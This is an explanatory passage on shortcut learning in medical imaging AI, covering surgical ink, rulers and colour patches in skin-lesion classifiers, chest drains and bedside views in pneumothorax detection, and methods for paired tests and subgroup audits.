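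A radiologist in Adelaide reviewed the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the bones had an unusual shape. Six of the 400 hips had severe deformities or signs of Paget's disease, which disrupts the structure of bone. The model was wrong on three of these six, compared with 2.5% of all the hips. It also missed a fracture in which the broken ends had moved well apart, which a human would rarely overlook. These failures don't look like hospital or scanner shortcuts, so a model can pass a matched test and still be unsafe for some patients. The team planned a randomised trial as the next step.

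A more recent evaluation found a similar weakness in a commercial product. *External validation of an AI-Based fracture detection tool* (2026) tested the product on 642 consecutive patients who had hip or pelvic X-rays after an injury. All of them had been injured and half were 82 or older, so the patients without fractures already resembled those with fractures in several ways and did not need to be matched on injury. Sensitivity was 87% and specificity was 86%, but specificity was only 29% among patients with old fractures (confidence interval 13% to 51%).

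### What matching cannot do

The result for old fractures is also a reason for caution about matched tests. Controls who resemble fracture patients are old and have often fallen before, so more of them will have healed fractures, worn joints and thin bones. Even a model that detects fractures without shortcuts may do worse on them because their X-rays are harder to read, so a fall in AUC after matching does not prove that a model uses a shortcut. Radiologists can help to settle the question by reading the same matched images. If they do well where the model fails, the images are not simply too difficult.

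Matching can also remove real signs of disease. A broken hip often leaves the leg shorter and turned outwards, which can be visible on the X-ray. If the notes recorded this and a tester matched on it, the controls would be people whose legs look the same for other reasons, and a model would be penalised for using a real sign. Other variables, such as the choice of view, are harder to classify. A patient with a broken hip may be unable to turn the leg for a side view, so the choice of view is a consequence of the fracture but not a sign of it in the bone. Before matching, the tester has to decide which variables the model may use.

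Matching doesn't balance variables that nobody recorded, unless they correlate with recorded ones. Badgeley and colleagues note that the largest public collections of medical X-rays lack the acquisition settings and hospital variables they used to detect shortcuts in their own model. Missing values cause a similar problem because the team treated "missing" as its own category. Two patients without a recorded department counted as a perfect match on department even if one came from the emergency room and the other from an outpatient clinic.

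Matching on many variables also has a drawback. Gower's measure gives each of the 19 variables equal weight, so a 40-year age difference adds less to the dissimilarity than a different technician does. Testers should check afterwards which variables still differ between the diseased patients and the controls, as Badgeley and colleagues did. If the AUC falls, they can repeat the test with one variable at a time, because matching on everything at once doesn't show which variable was responsible.

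A matched test set is small and unusual. The last one at Mount Sinai had 411 images but only 186 patients, and images of the same patient are not independent. The true uncertainty around 0.52 is therefore probably greater than the published interval of 0.46 to 0.58, and even that interval is consistent with a weak ability to detect fractures. The average age had also risen from 61 to 74 and the number of scanners had fallen from 11 to 6, so the result is weak evidence about younger patients or the missing scanners. The number of patients is the figure to look for in any study of this kind. For example, *Development and validation of a deep learning-based automatic detection and classification model* (Han, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used 10,010 hip images from four Chinese hospitals, but these came from 806 patients.

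## Changing only the mark: ink, rulers and colour patches in skin images

A matched control is a different patient, who may differ from the diseased one in ways nobody recorded. Paired images avoid this problem because they show the same patient or lesion and differ only in the suspected shortcut. Age, skin, diagnosis and clinic therefore cannot explain a change in the model's score. The tester needs only scores from the model.

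Skin lesions suit this method because a doctor can safely photograph a mole, draw on the skin beside it and photograph it again. Most of the images come from dermoscopy, in which a doctor photographs the skin through a lit magnifier. For each pair, the tester subtracts the model's score for the unmarked image from its score for the marked one. The tester then averages the differences to measure how strongly the model responds to the mark, and counts the lesions whose score crosses the decision threshold to find how many diagnoses change.

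### Surgical ink

Surgeons often outline a lesion with gentian violet, a purple dye, before they remove it. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler, Fink and colleagues, 2019) tested how this ink affects a neural network trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images and approved as a medical device for the European market. The researchers photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas (cancers of the pigment cells) with and without ink on the surrounding skin. They then cropped the ink out of the images by hand.

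| Images | Melanomas flagged (of 23) | Moles wrongly flagged (of 107) | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 | 84.1% | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 | 45.8% | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 23 | 3 | 97.2% | 0.993 |

The ink added 41 false alarms and one correct detection. The share of melanomas among the lesions the network flagged fell from 56% to 28%. The AUC fell much less than the specificity because the ink raised the melanomas' scores too, which left most of the ranking intact.

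An ordinary test set could even make the ink look helpful. If doctors had marked only the melanomas, the network would have flagged all 23, along with 17 moles, slightly better than its result without ink.

Cropping did more than remove the ink. The cropped images produced 3 false alarms, compared with 17 for the unmarked originals, which also had no ink. Cropping also enlarges the lesion in the image and removes surroundings such as hair and dark corners, and any of these changes could explain the improvement. Only the comparison between the marked and unmarked photographs isolates the ink, and even those may differ slightly in framing, lighting or pressure on the skin. A second unmarked photograph of each lesion would show how much the scores vary because of these differences, but random variation is unlikely to produce 41 extra false alarms.

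Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink was more common on melanomas than on moles in the training images. That is plausible, but a paired test shows only that ink raises the score, not why. A network might also react to violet lines because it had rarely seen any, or because they resemble irregular pigment. A clinic would get the same false alarms in each case, and the researchers advise against marking the skin before taking an image for such a network.

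### Scale bars

Many dermoscopic images include a small ruler or scale bar. Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021), in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, tested Moleanalyzer-pro, a commercial network trained on more than 150,000 images. They pasted six scale bars from different manufacturers onto images of 107 moles and 23 melanomas. Pasting, unlike taking a second photograph, leaves every pixel outside the bar unchanged.

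Without a bar, the network found 20 of the 23 melanomas and wrongly flagged 13 moles, a specificity of 87.9%. With four of the six bars, specificity fell to between 0% and 43.9%, which meant 60 to 107 false alarms. In the worst case, the network flagged every mole and still missed at least one melanoma, since its sensitivity did not exceed 95.7% with any bar. Two bars also lowered the AUC significantly, to 0.520 and 0.848. An AUC of 0.520 is close to guessing, so that bar removed most of the network's ability to rank the lesions, rather than just raising all the scores by a similar amount.

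The two bars that caused no significant loss of specificity are a useful control because they show that pasting a foreign object into an image is not enough to cause false alarms. A result for one ruler may therefore not hold for another, so a clinic should run the test with the scale that appears in its own images.

### Where the ruler story comes from

In a well-known anecdote about medical AI, a skin cancer model learned to recognise rulers instead of cancer. The story goes back to a 2017 Stanford University model that classified photographs of skin lesions about as well as 21 dermatologists. The usual reference is *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (Narla, Kuprel and colleagues, 2018), a three-page commentary prompted by two letters about automated diagnosis.

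Roberto Novoa, who co-wrote both the commentary and the original study, described the ruler effect as a small example of dataset bias in an interview for Dermatology Times' *The artificial brain as doctor*. He said the algorithm was more likely to classify an image as cancer if it contained a ruler, because images with rulers in the team's data were more often malignant. He gave no figures for how many images contained rulers, how much more often those lesions were malignant, or how much a ruler changed a score, and he did not say that the model had matched the dermatologists because of rulers.

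Novoa's observation also does not show on its own that the model used the rulers. Suppose 60% of the lesions photographed with a ruler are malignant, compared with 30% of the others. A model that diagnosed every lesion correctly without using rulers would still call 60% of the ruler images cancer and 30% of the rest. Testing whether rulers affect the diagnosis requires comparing benign lesions with and without rulers or, better, the same lesion with and without one. The scale-bar study made the second comparison, but on a different model and with dermoscopic images, whereas the Stanford team worked largely with ordinary photographs. The study makes the Stanford story more believable but does not show whether rulers affected the Stanford model's diagnoses.

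### Colour patches, pasted in and painted out

In the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), a public source of training data, coloured patches are a shortcut for identifying benign lesions. For *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) retrieved 19,298 images of benign lesions and 2,506 of malignant ones. A coloured oval patch lay beside the lesion in 8,973 of the benign images (46%) and in none of the malignant ones.

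A rule that classifies every lesion without a patch as malignant would therefore catch every cancer and correctly label 46% of the benign lesions. Its AUC is (1 + a − b)/2, as for the site-only baseline, but a and b are now the shares of malignant and benign images without a patch. With a = 1 and b = 0.535, the AUC is 0.73. The model that Nauta and colleagues trained on these images reached 0.89.

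The team adapted only the final layers of VGG16, a standard pretrained network. To test the model, they used a painting program to replace the patches in benign test images with artificial skin. They also pasted patches from benign images beside malignant lesions. Finally, they painted out all the patches in the training images, trained a second model on the edited images and repeated the tests.

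| Test images | Measure | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, with their own patches | Specificity | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| The same images, patches painted out | Specificity | 0.788 | 0.993 |
| Malignant, unedited | Sensitivity | 0.886 | 0.839 |
| The same images, patches pasted in | Sensitivity | 0.191 | 0.512 |

The last two rows cover 361 malignant lesions. The original model found about 320 of them without a patch and 69 with one, so the patch made it miss about 251, or 78%, of the cancers it had found. Nauta and colleagues describe the loss as 69.5% of the cancers that the model had first classified correctly, but 69.5% is the share of all 361 lesions.

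Removing patches had a much smaller effect than adding them. Removing them raised the malignancy score in 99.7% of the benign images, by 0.27 on average, but only 21% crossed the threshold of 0.4, because most of these lesions looked benign enough without the patch. A tester who had only removed patches would have found some extra false alarms but overlooked the far more dangerous error, a missed cancer. That error could not appear in the archive's test images, because none of them combines a patch with a malignant lesion. It is unknown how often a clinic would produce such an image.

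The patches also inflated the model's specificity on the unedited test set, which was 0.750 overall but 0.537 on benign images without patches. Painting out the patches would have lowered the overall figure to about 0.65, the weighted average of 0.788 for the 46% of benign images that had patches and 0.537 for the rest.

Petrie, Larson and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying acceptable artefact ranges for dermatologic classification algorithms*, came across the same shortcut while preparing a different study. In their early experiments with the ISIC archive, two other types of network used the coloured disks as cues, so the researchers cropped the images by hand.

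### Was it the patch or the editing?

Editing an image can leave traces that change a model's score. The earlier paper *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets* (Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues, 2019) hid more and more of the lesion and checked whether a network could still learn to classify the images, much like the tests with covered lungs. An already trained model may react to an unfamiliar cover, so Nauta and colleagues painted in skin instead and checked their edits in several ways.

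1. They repainted random ovals near the edges of images that had no patch. If repainting itself affected the diagnosis, the scores should have changed. For the original model, sensitivity fell from 0.902 to 0.870 and specificity rose from 0.537 to 0.559. Most scores stayed about the same.
2. They looked at the images whose scores had changed most. In many of them the new skin covered part of the lesion. In a few it covered the marks of a ruler, and the score for malignancy fell, which suggests a second shortcut.
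3. They discarded 131 malignant images in which the pasted patch overlapped the lesion. Including them made no significant difference.
4. In the remaining malignant images, they painted skin over exactly the area where the patch had gone. The scores did not show the same large drops, so the patch had not simply hidden something important.

The fourth check is the most convincing because it separates the patch from its position. It doesn't show whether a different object would have had the same effect. To test that, a tester could paste in a plain disc of the same size, or a piece of skin from another image, and compare the drop. Programs that regenerate the whole image can also alter the lesion, so their edits need further checks.

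Painting out a mark also requires an outline that covers all of it. The outlines that Nauta and colleagues took from earlier work sometimes missed part of a patch. The painting program could have used the leftover coloured pixels to redraw the patch instead of removing it, so the researchers widened every outline first.

### Why retraining was only a partial cure

After retraining, the patches had little effect in benign images, but pasting them beside malignant lesions still lowered sensitivity from 0.839 to 0.512. The retrained model's training images contained no patches, and Nauta and colleagues suggest that its scores were unreliable because the patches were so unlike those images. If so, a mark can strongly affect a model's output even when the model has learned no link between that mark and a diagnosis. Likewise, the ink's effect on Moleanalyzer-type networks need not come from inked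 melanomas in the training data.

The painted skin may have introduced a shortcut of its own. In the retraining data it occurred in 46% of the benign images and in no malignant ones, so it predicted the label exactly as well as the patches had. Nauta and colleagues raise this possibility and see little evidence for it, but their results are more consistent with it than they suggest. When they repainted random ovals, the retrained model's sensitivity fell by 7.5 percentage points, from 0.868 to 0.793, compared with 3.2 points for the original model. Its specificity also rose by more. Both changes would be expected if the retrained model treated repainted skin as a weak sign of a benign lesion. This shortcut would not explain the drop after pasting, though, because a pasted patch is not repainted skin. The paper proposes that developers prevent the shortcut by repainting random areas in both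 malignant and benign training images.

Images with patches may also share other features. Even with the patches painted out, the retrained model correctly classified 99.3% of these benign lesions, compared with 58.6% of the benign lesions that had never had a patch. Nauta and colleagues suspect that patches tended to accompany lesions that were easy to recognise as benign. Many of these images may also have come from the same clinic or camera. Painting over the patch would leave other traces of that source in the image, and the retrained model could have learned those instead.

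Results on the full test set would not have distinguished the two models. Sensitivity was 0.902 before retraining and 0.868 after it, specificity was 0.750 and 0.775, and the two models' scores had a correlation of 0.96. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are useful*, had tried a different way to stop a model from relying on the same patches. They left the images unchanged and added a penalty during training whenever the patch area influenced the model's output. According to Nauta and colleagues, this improved performance modestly. But if only benign lesions in the test images have patches, the score cannot show whether such a method has worked, because ignoring the patches gives the model no advantage. As before, testing this requires images of malignant lesions with patches beside them.

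### Changing the image by degrees

Some acquisition traces, such as sharpness and colour, vary by degree. After cropping out the coloured disks, Petrie and colleagues changed one property of each test image at a time, in four steps of increasing strength, and measured the AUC at each step. They did this both for telling melanoma from other lesions and for deciding whether a lesion needs a biopsy or only follow-up. The table shows results for one of their two networks at the strongest setting.

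| Change | Melanoma or other | Biopsy or follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Blur | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| Shift towards blue | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Stronger colour saturation | 0.91 | 0.98 |

A fall in AUC after an edit of this kind doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut. Blur destroys fine detail in the lesion, so a model that used only real signs of melanoma would also do worse. Graded tests are better for finding the range of images a model can handle, and Petrie and colleagues propose that software should reject images outside that range.

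The biopsy task gives some reason to suspect that the networks partly learned the colour of each clinic's images. Its labels depended partly on how doctors had confirmed each diagnosis. Any lesion with a laboratory diagnosis counted as "biopsy", even an ordinary mole, while benign lesions diagnosed by other means counted as "follow-up". Clinics that remove many lesions therefore probably supplied more "biopsy" images, and clinics that monitor moles more "follow-up" images. Both networks did much better on this task than on diagnosing melanoma, and the strongest blue tint lowered their AUC by 0.15, compared with about 0.1 for melanoma. Learning clinic colour would explain both results, but Petrie and colleagues did not test this explanation, and colour is also a real feature of suspicious lesions.

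### How common the marks are

To decide which marks to check first, a tester needs to know how often each one occurs and whether it correlates with the diagnosis. Until recently, this meant counting by hand. For *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020) labelled the marks in 2,594 ISIC images and 872 images from a dermoscopy atlas to study how they act as confounders. In *DermArtifactDB*, Gómez-Martínez, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) published labels for seven kinds of mark in 20,211 images from three public collections. These are some of the shares they report.

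| Mark | ISIC-2019 (19,000 images) | Derm7pt (1,011 images) | PH2 (200 images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair | 56.8% | 64.8% | 37.5% |
| Gel bubbles | 37.2% | 76.2% | 34.0% |
| Dark corners | 32.7% | 1.7% | 92.0% |
| Ruler markings | 20.3% | Infrequent | None |

Ink appears in 3 of the 200 PH2 images and coloured patches in none. The paper's text gives no percentages for ink or patches in ISIC-2019, but readers can calculate them from the released labels. Dark corners differ so much between Derm7pt and PH2 that they would be a good indicator of which site an image came from in any dataset that combined the two.

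Gómez-Martínez and colleagues do not report how often each mark occurs with each diagnosis, so their figures don't show which marks are potential shortcuts. The best evidence comes from the older studies and is uneven. Nauta and colleagues counted the colour patches and found them only beside benign lesions. They also cite Rieger and colleagues' observation that rulers are more common beside malignant lesions in the ISIC archive, which agrees with what Novoa said about Stanford's data. For ink, Winkler and colleagues offer only a suspicion about training images.

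Testers can check this with the new labels, because each label carries its image's identifier and the collections publish the diagnoses. They can calculate the share of malignant images with a given mark, a, and the share of benign images with it, b, and put both into the same formula. If 30% of malignant and 15% of benign images contained a ruler, the ruler alone would give an AUC of 0.575. Testers should repeat the count within each contributing clinic, because ISIC-2019 combines images from Austria, Australia and Barcelona, and a single clinic that uses rulers and sees many cancers could create the whole association. A paired test is still needed when the AUC is low, since a mark that is rare in the test set can still change the model's diagnosis wherever it appears.

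The labels are reliable enough for such counts, with some exceptions. Two automatic methods labelled every image, and a dermatologist and a computer-vision researcher reviewed the labels on which the methods disagreed. The reviewers agreed on 94.3% of these labels before discussing them. They agreed almost perfectly on patches and rulers and least on gel borders and bubbles. Nobody checked most of the labels on which the automatic methods agreed. A spot check of these labels in ISIC-2019 found errors in 2.8%, and in PH2, where experts had labelled every image independently, 5.5% were wrong.

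Random errors would only make an association look weaker than it is, but errors that depend on the diagnosis could create one. Gómez-Martínez and colleagues list blue-white areas within a lesion among the things most easily mistaken for ink, and dermatologists regard such areas as a sign of melanoma. If both automatic methods mislabelled some of these areas as ink, ink would seem to be associated with melanoma even where no surgeon had marked the skin. Very dark lesions that reach the edge of the image could inflate the count of dark corners in the same way. The labels also record only whether a mark is visible anywhere in the image, so a single ruler line at the border counts as much as a scale across the whole image. Before relying on an association, a tester should look at a sample of the labelled images from each diagnosis.

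## Shortcuts that external tests miss: chest drains and bedside X-rays

An external test exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut stops predicting the disease at the new hospital. Lettering, compression and image processing usually differ between hospitals, but medical practice differs much less. A shortcut that comes from how doctors treat or examine sick patients can therefore work just as well at a hospital that supplied no training data. The best-documented example is the chest drain.

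In a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, air gets between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a drain, a tube through the chest wall that lets the air out, and take more X-rays afterwards to check the lung. As long as some air remains, these later images are also labelled as pneumothorax. The tube is easier to see than the thin line at the edge of the lung, so a model can easily learn to use it as a shortcut. But a drain appears in the image only after someone has decided to treat the patient, so the patients a model could help most, those whose pneumothorax nobody has noticed, don't have one.

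### The subgroup behind the average

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "hidden stratification" for this kind of problem, in which a dataset contains unlabelled subgroups and a good average can conceal poor results in one of them. The team examined a copy of CheXNet, a widely used network trained on the NIH chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing the model's errors noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, also a radiologist, then labelled the drains in the test set and found them in 80% of the images with a pneumothorax. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

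These three figures are slightly inconsistent. If both groups share the same healthy images, the overall AUC should be the average of the two group AUCs, weighted by the number of cases, which is 0.91. The team may have used slightly different sets of images. The paper also reports that a flag was correct 90% of the time for cases with drains and 60% for cases without, but this comparison probably exaggerates the difference because there were only a quarter as many cases without drains. With the same false alarms, the 90% would fall to 69% even if the model found those cases just as often.

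Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, showed that the shortcut carries over to another hospital. They trained networks on up to 24,000 CheXpert images and tested them on CheXpert and NIH images. Each test used 300 images with a pneumothorax and 300 with neither a pneumothorax nor a drain. The table gives the AUCs for the largest training set.

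| Pneumothorax images in the test | CheXpert (internal) | NIH (external) |
|---|---|---|
| Half with drains | 0.810 | 0.744 |
| All with drains | 0.847 | 0.811 |
| None with drains | 0.767 | 0.655 |

An external test on treated patients alone would have given an AUC of 0.811, almost the same as the mixed internal result of 0.810. A developer could have reported that the model performed just as well at the new site, although its AUC for untreated patients there was only 0.655.

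### Drain or size?

Doctors are more likely to drain a large pneumothorax, so untreated ones could be harder for anyone to see. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* (Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues, 2022) tested CheXNet in Munich on 6,258 X-rays of patients lying on their backs. The data included the width of the air gap, so the researchers could check whether drained cases were larger. Drains were about equally common with narrow and wide gaps.

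When the model had to rank untreated patients above healthy patients with drains, its AUC was between 0.483 and 0.593, depending on the width of the gap. Even for gaps of more than 2 cm, it was 0.550 (95% confidence interval 0.495 to 0.605). When the model had to rank treated patients above healthy patients without drains, its AUC was between 0.801 and 0.875, so the width of the gap cannot explain the difference.

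Untreated cases were not too difficult for doctors to read. In a second Munich group, 563 emergency patients had standing X-rays free of drains and other foreign material. CheXNet detected pneumothorax with an AUC of 0.719, compared with 0.964 for the combined readings of trainee radiologists and 0.837 for those of trainees in other specialties. Senior radiologists made the reference diagnosis from the same X-rays, which may have slightly favoured the trainee radiologists.

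The shares of sick and healthy patients with drains in such data determine how well a model could score without looking at the lungs. *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* (Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues, 2021) used about half of the Munich images. Drains were present in 74.9% of the patients with a pneumothorax on one side and 12.7% of the healthy ones. A rule that only looks for a drain would therefore have an AUC of (1 + 0.749 − 0.127)/2 = 0.81. CheXNet and another algorithm trained only on public data reached at most 0.778 overall. The pairs on which CheXNet did so badly, an untreated pneumothorax patient and a healthy patient with a drain, made up only 3% of all pairs in this test set (0.251 × 0.127), so they hardly affected the overall AUC.

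Kina and Petersen tested the shortcut in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) by selecting training images so that 75% of the patients with a pneumothorax had a drain and 75% of the others did not. A standard network trained on these CheXpert images had an AUC of 0.995 on test images that followed the pattern and 0.226 on images that broke it. On the images that broke it, the network usually gave patients with a drain but no pneumothorax higher scores than patients with a pneumothorax but no drain. A classifier built on a frozen foundation model was also biased, scoring images with drains too high and those without too low. The test set had only 100 images, and a program had supplied the drain labels for CheXpert, but random labelling errors would tend to weaken such a contrast.

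### Models that do well without drains

Some pneumothorax models don't show this weakness. *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (Graf, Sitek and colleagues, 2020) reports comparable performance with and without drains for a model that first outlines the lungs. *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (Seah, Tang and colleagues, 2021) tested a commercial model that the Australian company Annalise.ai had trained to recognise 124 findings, including drains. The model's AUC for an ordinary pneumothorax was 0.981 on 2,557 examinations, and it did no worse on patients without drains. Several of the researchers worked for the company, and the test images came from the same population as the training images.

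To calculate the AUC for patients without drains, they removed everyone with a drain, including healthy patients. This tests whether the model can find an untreated pneumothorax, but not whether a drain causes false alarms. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* has the same limitation, because its two systems reached AUCs above 0.94 on data without drains.

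A later study by Hillis and colleagues suggests that false alarms can remain. According to Radiology Business' *AI triages pneumothorax patients with differentiated diagnoses*, the specificity of Annalise.ai's model fell below 80% in some situations. The researchers suspect that accompanying findings led the model to flag patients whose pneumothorax had already resolved. They add that a human reader might use the same findings to catch more cases. Such a false alarm is usually less dangerous than a missed pneumothorax, but a hospital that uses the model to sort its reading queue would move treated patients ahead of others.

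### Bedside X-rays

Hospitals everywhere X-ray their sickest patients in bed, so a model can still use the patient's position as a shortcut at a new hospital. The department test at Mount Sinai and the effect of shoulder position on the COVID-19 model showed that networks can pick up related clues. Besides the change of view and the larger heart shadow, bedside images differ because air and fluid move when a patient lies down. When a patient stands, free air rises to the top of the chest and fluid sinks to the bottom, where both are fairly easy to see. When the patient lies down, the air collects at the front and the fluid spreads out behind the lung. Rueckel and colleagues add that their bedside patients had more other diseases, and that images from mobile units are more often tilted or rotated.

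*Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* measures the link between view and diagnosis in the NIH collection. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of a consolidation label (dense, filled-in lung) were 3.27 times as high in front-to-back (AP) images as in back-to-front ones. The ratio was 1.66 for fluid around the lungs and 1.19 for an enlarged heart. If these ratios are close to the unadjusted ones, the view alone would give an AUC of about 0.64 for consolidation and 0.56 for fluid. Both are much lower than the drain's 0.81, but a model can combine the view with other clues.

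A tester can score standing and bedside images separately to find out how much position contributes. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* does this for two commercial tools, using CT scans as the reference.

| Measure | Tool | Standing (PA) | Bedside (AP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity, airspace disease | A | 94.8% | 82.1% |
| Specificity, airspace disease | B | 94.4% | 86.1% |
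| Sensitivity, fluid around the lungs | A | 85.6% | 82.6% |
| Sensitivity, fluid around the lungs | B | 72.3% | 44.7% |

A shortcut could explain the lower specificity at the bedside, since a model that treats the bedside view as a sign of disease would flag more healthy patients there. Poorer images and other illnesses could have the same effect. The shortcut would not explain Tool B's loss of sensitivity, because a model that associated the bedside view with fluid should miss fewer cases there. The more likely cause is that fluid is harder to see in a patient lying down.

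Pneumothorax models also tend to do worse on bedside X-rays. Patients who were not upright had the largest drop in AUC of the four subgroups that Seah and colleagues tested, although it stayed within the limit the team had set. Health Imaging's *New study highlights the need to include more challenging datasets* reports a similar weakness in a product approved for the European market. The true drop in performance may be larger, because radiologists can also miss a pneumothorax on these images and label the patient healthy. Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, avoided this labeling problem by testing only patients who were lying down and checking each side of the chest against a CT scan.

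### How to run a subgroup audit

A subgroup audit tests a model separately on groups of patients whom the hospital treats or images differently. It needs the model's scores but not its weights.

1. Follow a patient through the hospital and list each point at which staff act on a suspected diagnosis or change how they take the image. For pneumothorax, these include inserting a drain and X-raying the patient in bed.
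2. Decide which patients the model is meant to help, such as those without a drain.
3. Choose the smallest loss of performance that would be unacceptable, and work out how many cases are needed to detect it.
4. Label the subgroups in a sample of both diseased and healthy images.
5. Calculate sensitivity and specificity at the hospital's threshold for each subgroup, with confidence intervals. Compare AUCs for each combination of diseased and healthy subgroups as well.

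Suppose a hospital that supplied no training data tests a model on X-rays of 1,000 patients, one each, and finds these results.

| Patients | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, drain | 80 | 76 (95%) |
| Pneumothorax, no drain | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| No pneumothorax, drain | 90 | 45 (50%) |
| No pneumothorax, no drain | 810 | 27 (3%) |

The model misses 12 of the 20 untreated patients, although its overall sensitivity of 84% and specificity of 92% look respectable for an external test. Sensitivity would also be 84% at a second hospital where 80% of the pneumothorax images show drains, if the model behaved the same way there. At a hospital where only half show drains, sensitivity would be about 68%, and the developers might wrongly attribute the drop to the scanners.

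A quick way to check for this shortcut is to count how many of a model's false alarms are on images with drains. Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, found that 40% of a pneumothorax model's false alarms were on such images, compared with 16% expected if drains had no influence. The share fell to 19% after retraining against the shortcut. In the example above, 45 of the 72 false alarms (63%) have a drain, compared with 10% of all healthy patients.

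Retraining also raised the AUC on images without drains at outside sites, for instance from 0.701 to 0.898 in Nagoya, Japan. Relying on drains may therefore have made the original model less accurate, although Zhao and colleagues also changed other parts of the training.

### Labelling the sample

Public collections rarely record drains, but people without medical training can label them. In *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (2023), by Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues, two annotators with no medical background studied guidelines and then labelled drains in 3,543 images from the NIH collection. A drain detector trained on these labels had an AUC of about 0.92 on the annotators' test labels and between 0.90 and 0.93 on a radiologist's.

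That is good enough to look for a problem, but Cheplygina and colleagues warn against using such labels to claim that one algorithm outperforms another. They kept only images on which both annotators were certain, which excludes the difficult ones. They also chose only images labelled as pneumothorax, so the NIH labels cannot show whether drains cause false alarms in healthy patients. An audit needs labels for those patients too, and an expert should check at least a sample.

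### How many cases are enough?

The number of patients in the subgroup determines how precise the result is. In the example, the 95% confidence interval for the 40% sensitivity is roughly 22% to 61%. That is wide, but it is far enough below the 95% for treated patients to reveal the problem. Approving a model requires more cases than rejecting a bad one. For an expected sensitivity s and a margin of error d, the approximate number of diseased patients needed is

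n = 1.96² × s(1 − s)/d²

With s = 0.8 and d = 0.1, this gives 62 untreated patients, and halving the margin to 0.05 raises the number to 246. If one pneumothorax in five is untreated, a random sample would need about 310 pneumothorax cases to include 62 untreated ones, so searching for untreated patients directly is more efficient. For AUCs, Rudolph and colleagues had margins of about 0.065 with 107 untreated patients and 0.05 with 170, each compared with 627 healthy patients who had drains.

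Seah and colleagues show how to set the rule in advance. They counted an AUC loss of more than 0.05 as clinically important. To estimate uncertainty, they used bootstrapping, drawing many random samples from the test data with replacement and recalculating the AUC difference each time. A subgroup passed only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lay above −0.05. They widened the intervals to account for chance findings across eight comparisons. If an interval includes both no loss and an unacceptable loss, the audit is inconclusive and needs more cases. When patients have several images each, the tester should sample by patient rather than by image.

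Results from small subgroups can still be misleading. When there was no drain, the commercial model appeared to do better on tension pneumothorax, a dangerous form in which the heart and windpipe shift to the other side. But the test set had only 49 cases of tension pneumothorax, 10 of them with drains, and Seah and colleagues attribute the result to these small numbers.

### Subgroups nobody thought of

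An audit can only test subgroups that someone has thought of and labelled. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* therefore advises developers to record the information needed to identify relevant groups, including the scanner. But *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that failures do not always follow recorded categories, and *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) adds that clinical records may not include differences in the image signal.

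Testers can look for unknown subgroups by reviewing errors by eye, which is how the drain problem was found, or by having a program group images with similar internal features. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried the second method on the pneumothorax images and compared a group with many errors to one with few. Drains were present in 17% of the high-error group and 84% of the low-error group, so a person comparing them would probably have noticed the difference. On a collection of bone X-rays, the same method failed to separate images with metal implants from the rest.

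*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes* objects to such grouping more generally, because networks learn to ignore variation irrelevant to their task, so their features may not separate the images on which they fail. This is less of a problem for shortcuts, because a network that relies on a drain must keep some information about it.

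## What heat maps and generated images can and cannot show

Controlled experiments suggest that heat maps are less reliable for finding unsuspected shortcuts than they seem. A heat map colours the parts of an image that influenced the model's score, so a tester might quickly notice a chest drain or side marker without having suspected it. Generated images serve the narrower purpose of measuring how a diagnosis changes when a program alters one feature of an X-ray, but the program may alter the disease as well.

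### How a heat map is computed

The simplest kind, a gradient map, takes three steps.

1. Run the X-ray through the model and record the disease score z, before its conversion to a probability.
2. For each pixel x, calculate how much z would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. This is the gradient, ∂z/∂x. The software finds it for all pixels at once, much as it finds the adjustments to the weights during training.
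3. Ignore the sign and give the pixels with the largest values the brightest colours.

A gradient measures only the effect of tiny changes. If a network's response to a white marker has already reached its maximum, making the marker slightly brighter doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero, even though removing the marker might change the score a lot. Several variants are meant to correct such faults. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image, integrated gradients adds up the gradients as the image fades in from black, and guided backpropagation discards negative signals as they pass back to the pixels.

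A class activation map uses the network's last layer of features instead of the pixels. A typical network turns an X-ray 224 pixels wide into a grid of 7 × 7 cells and records how strongly each feature appears in each cell. To get the score, it averages every feature over the grid, multiplies the averages by weights and adds them up. The map leaves out the averaging and shows the weighted sum for each cell:

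M(cell) = w₁A₁(cell) + w₂A₂(cell) + …

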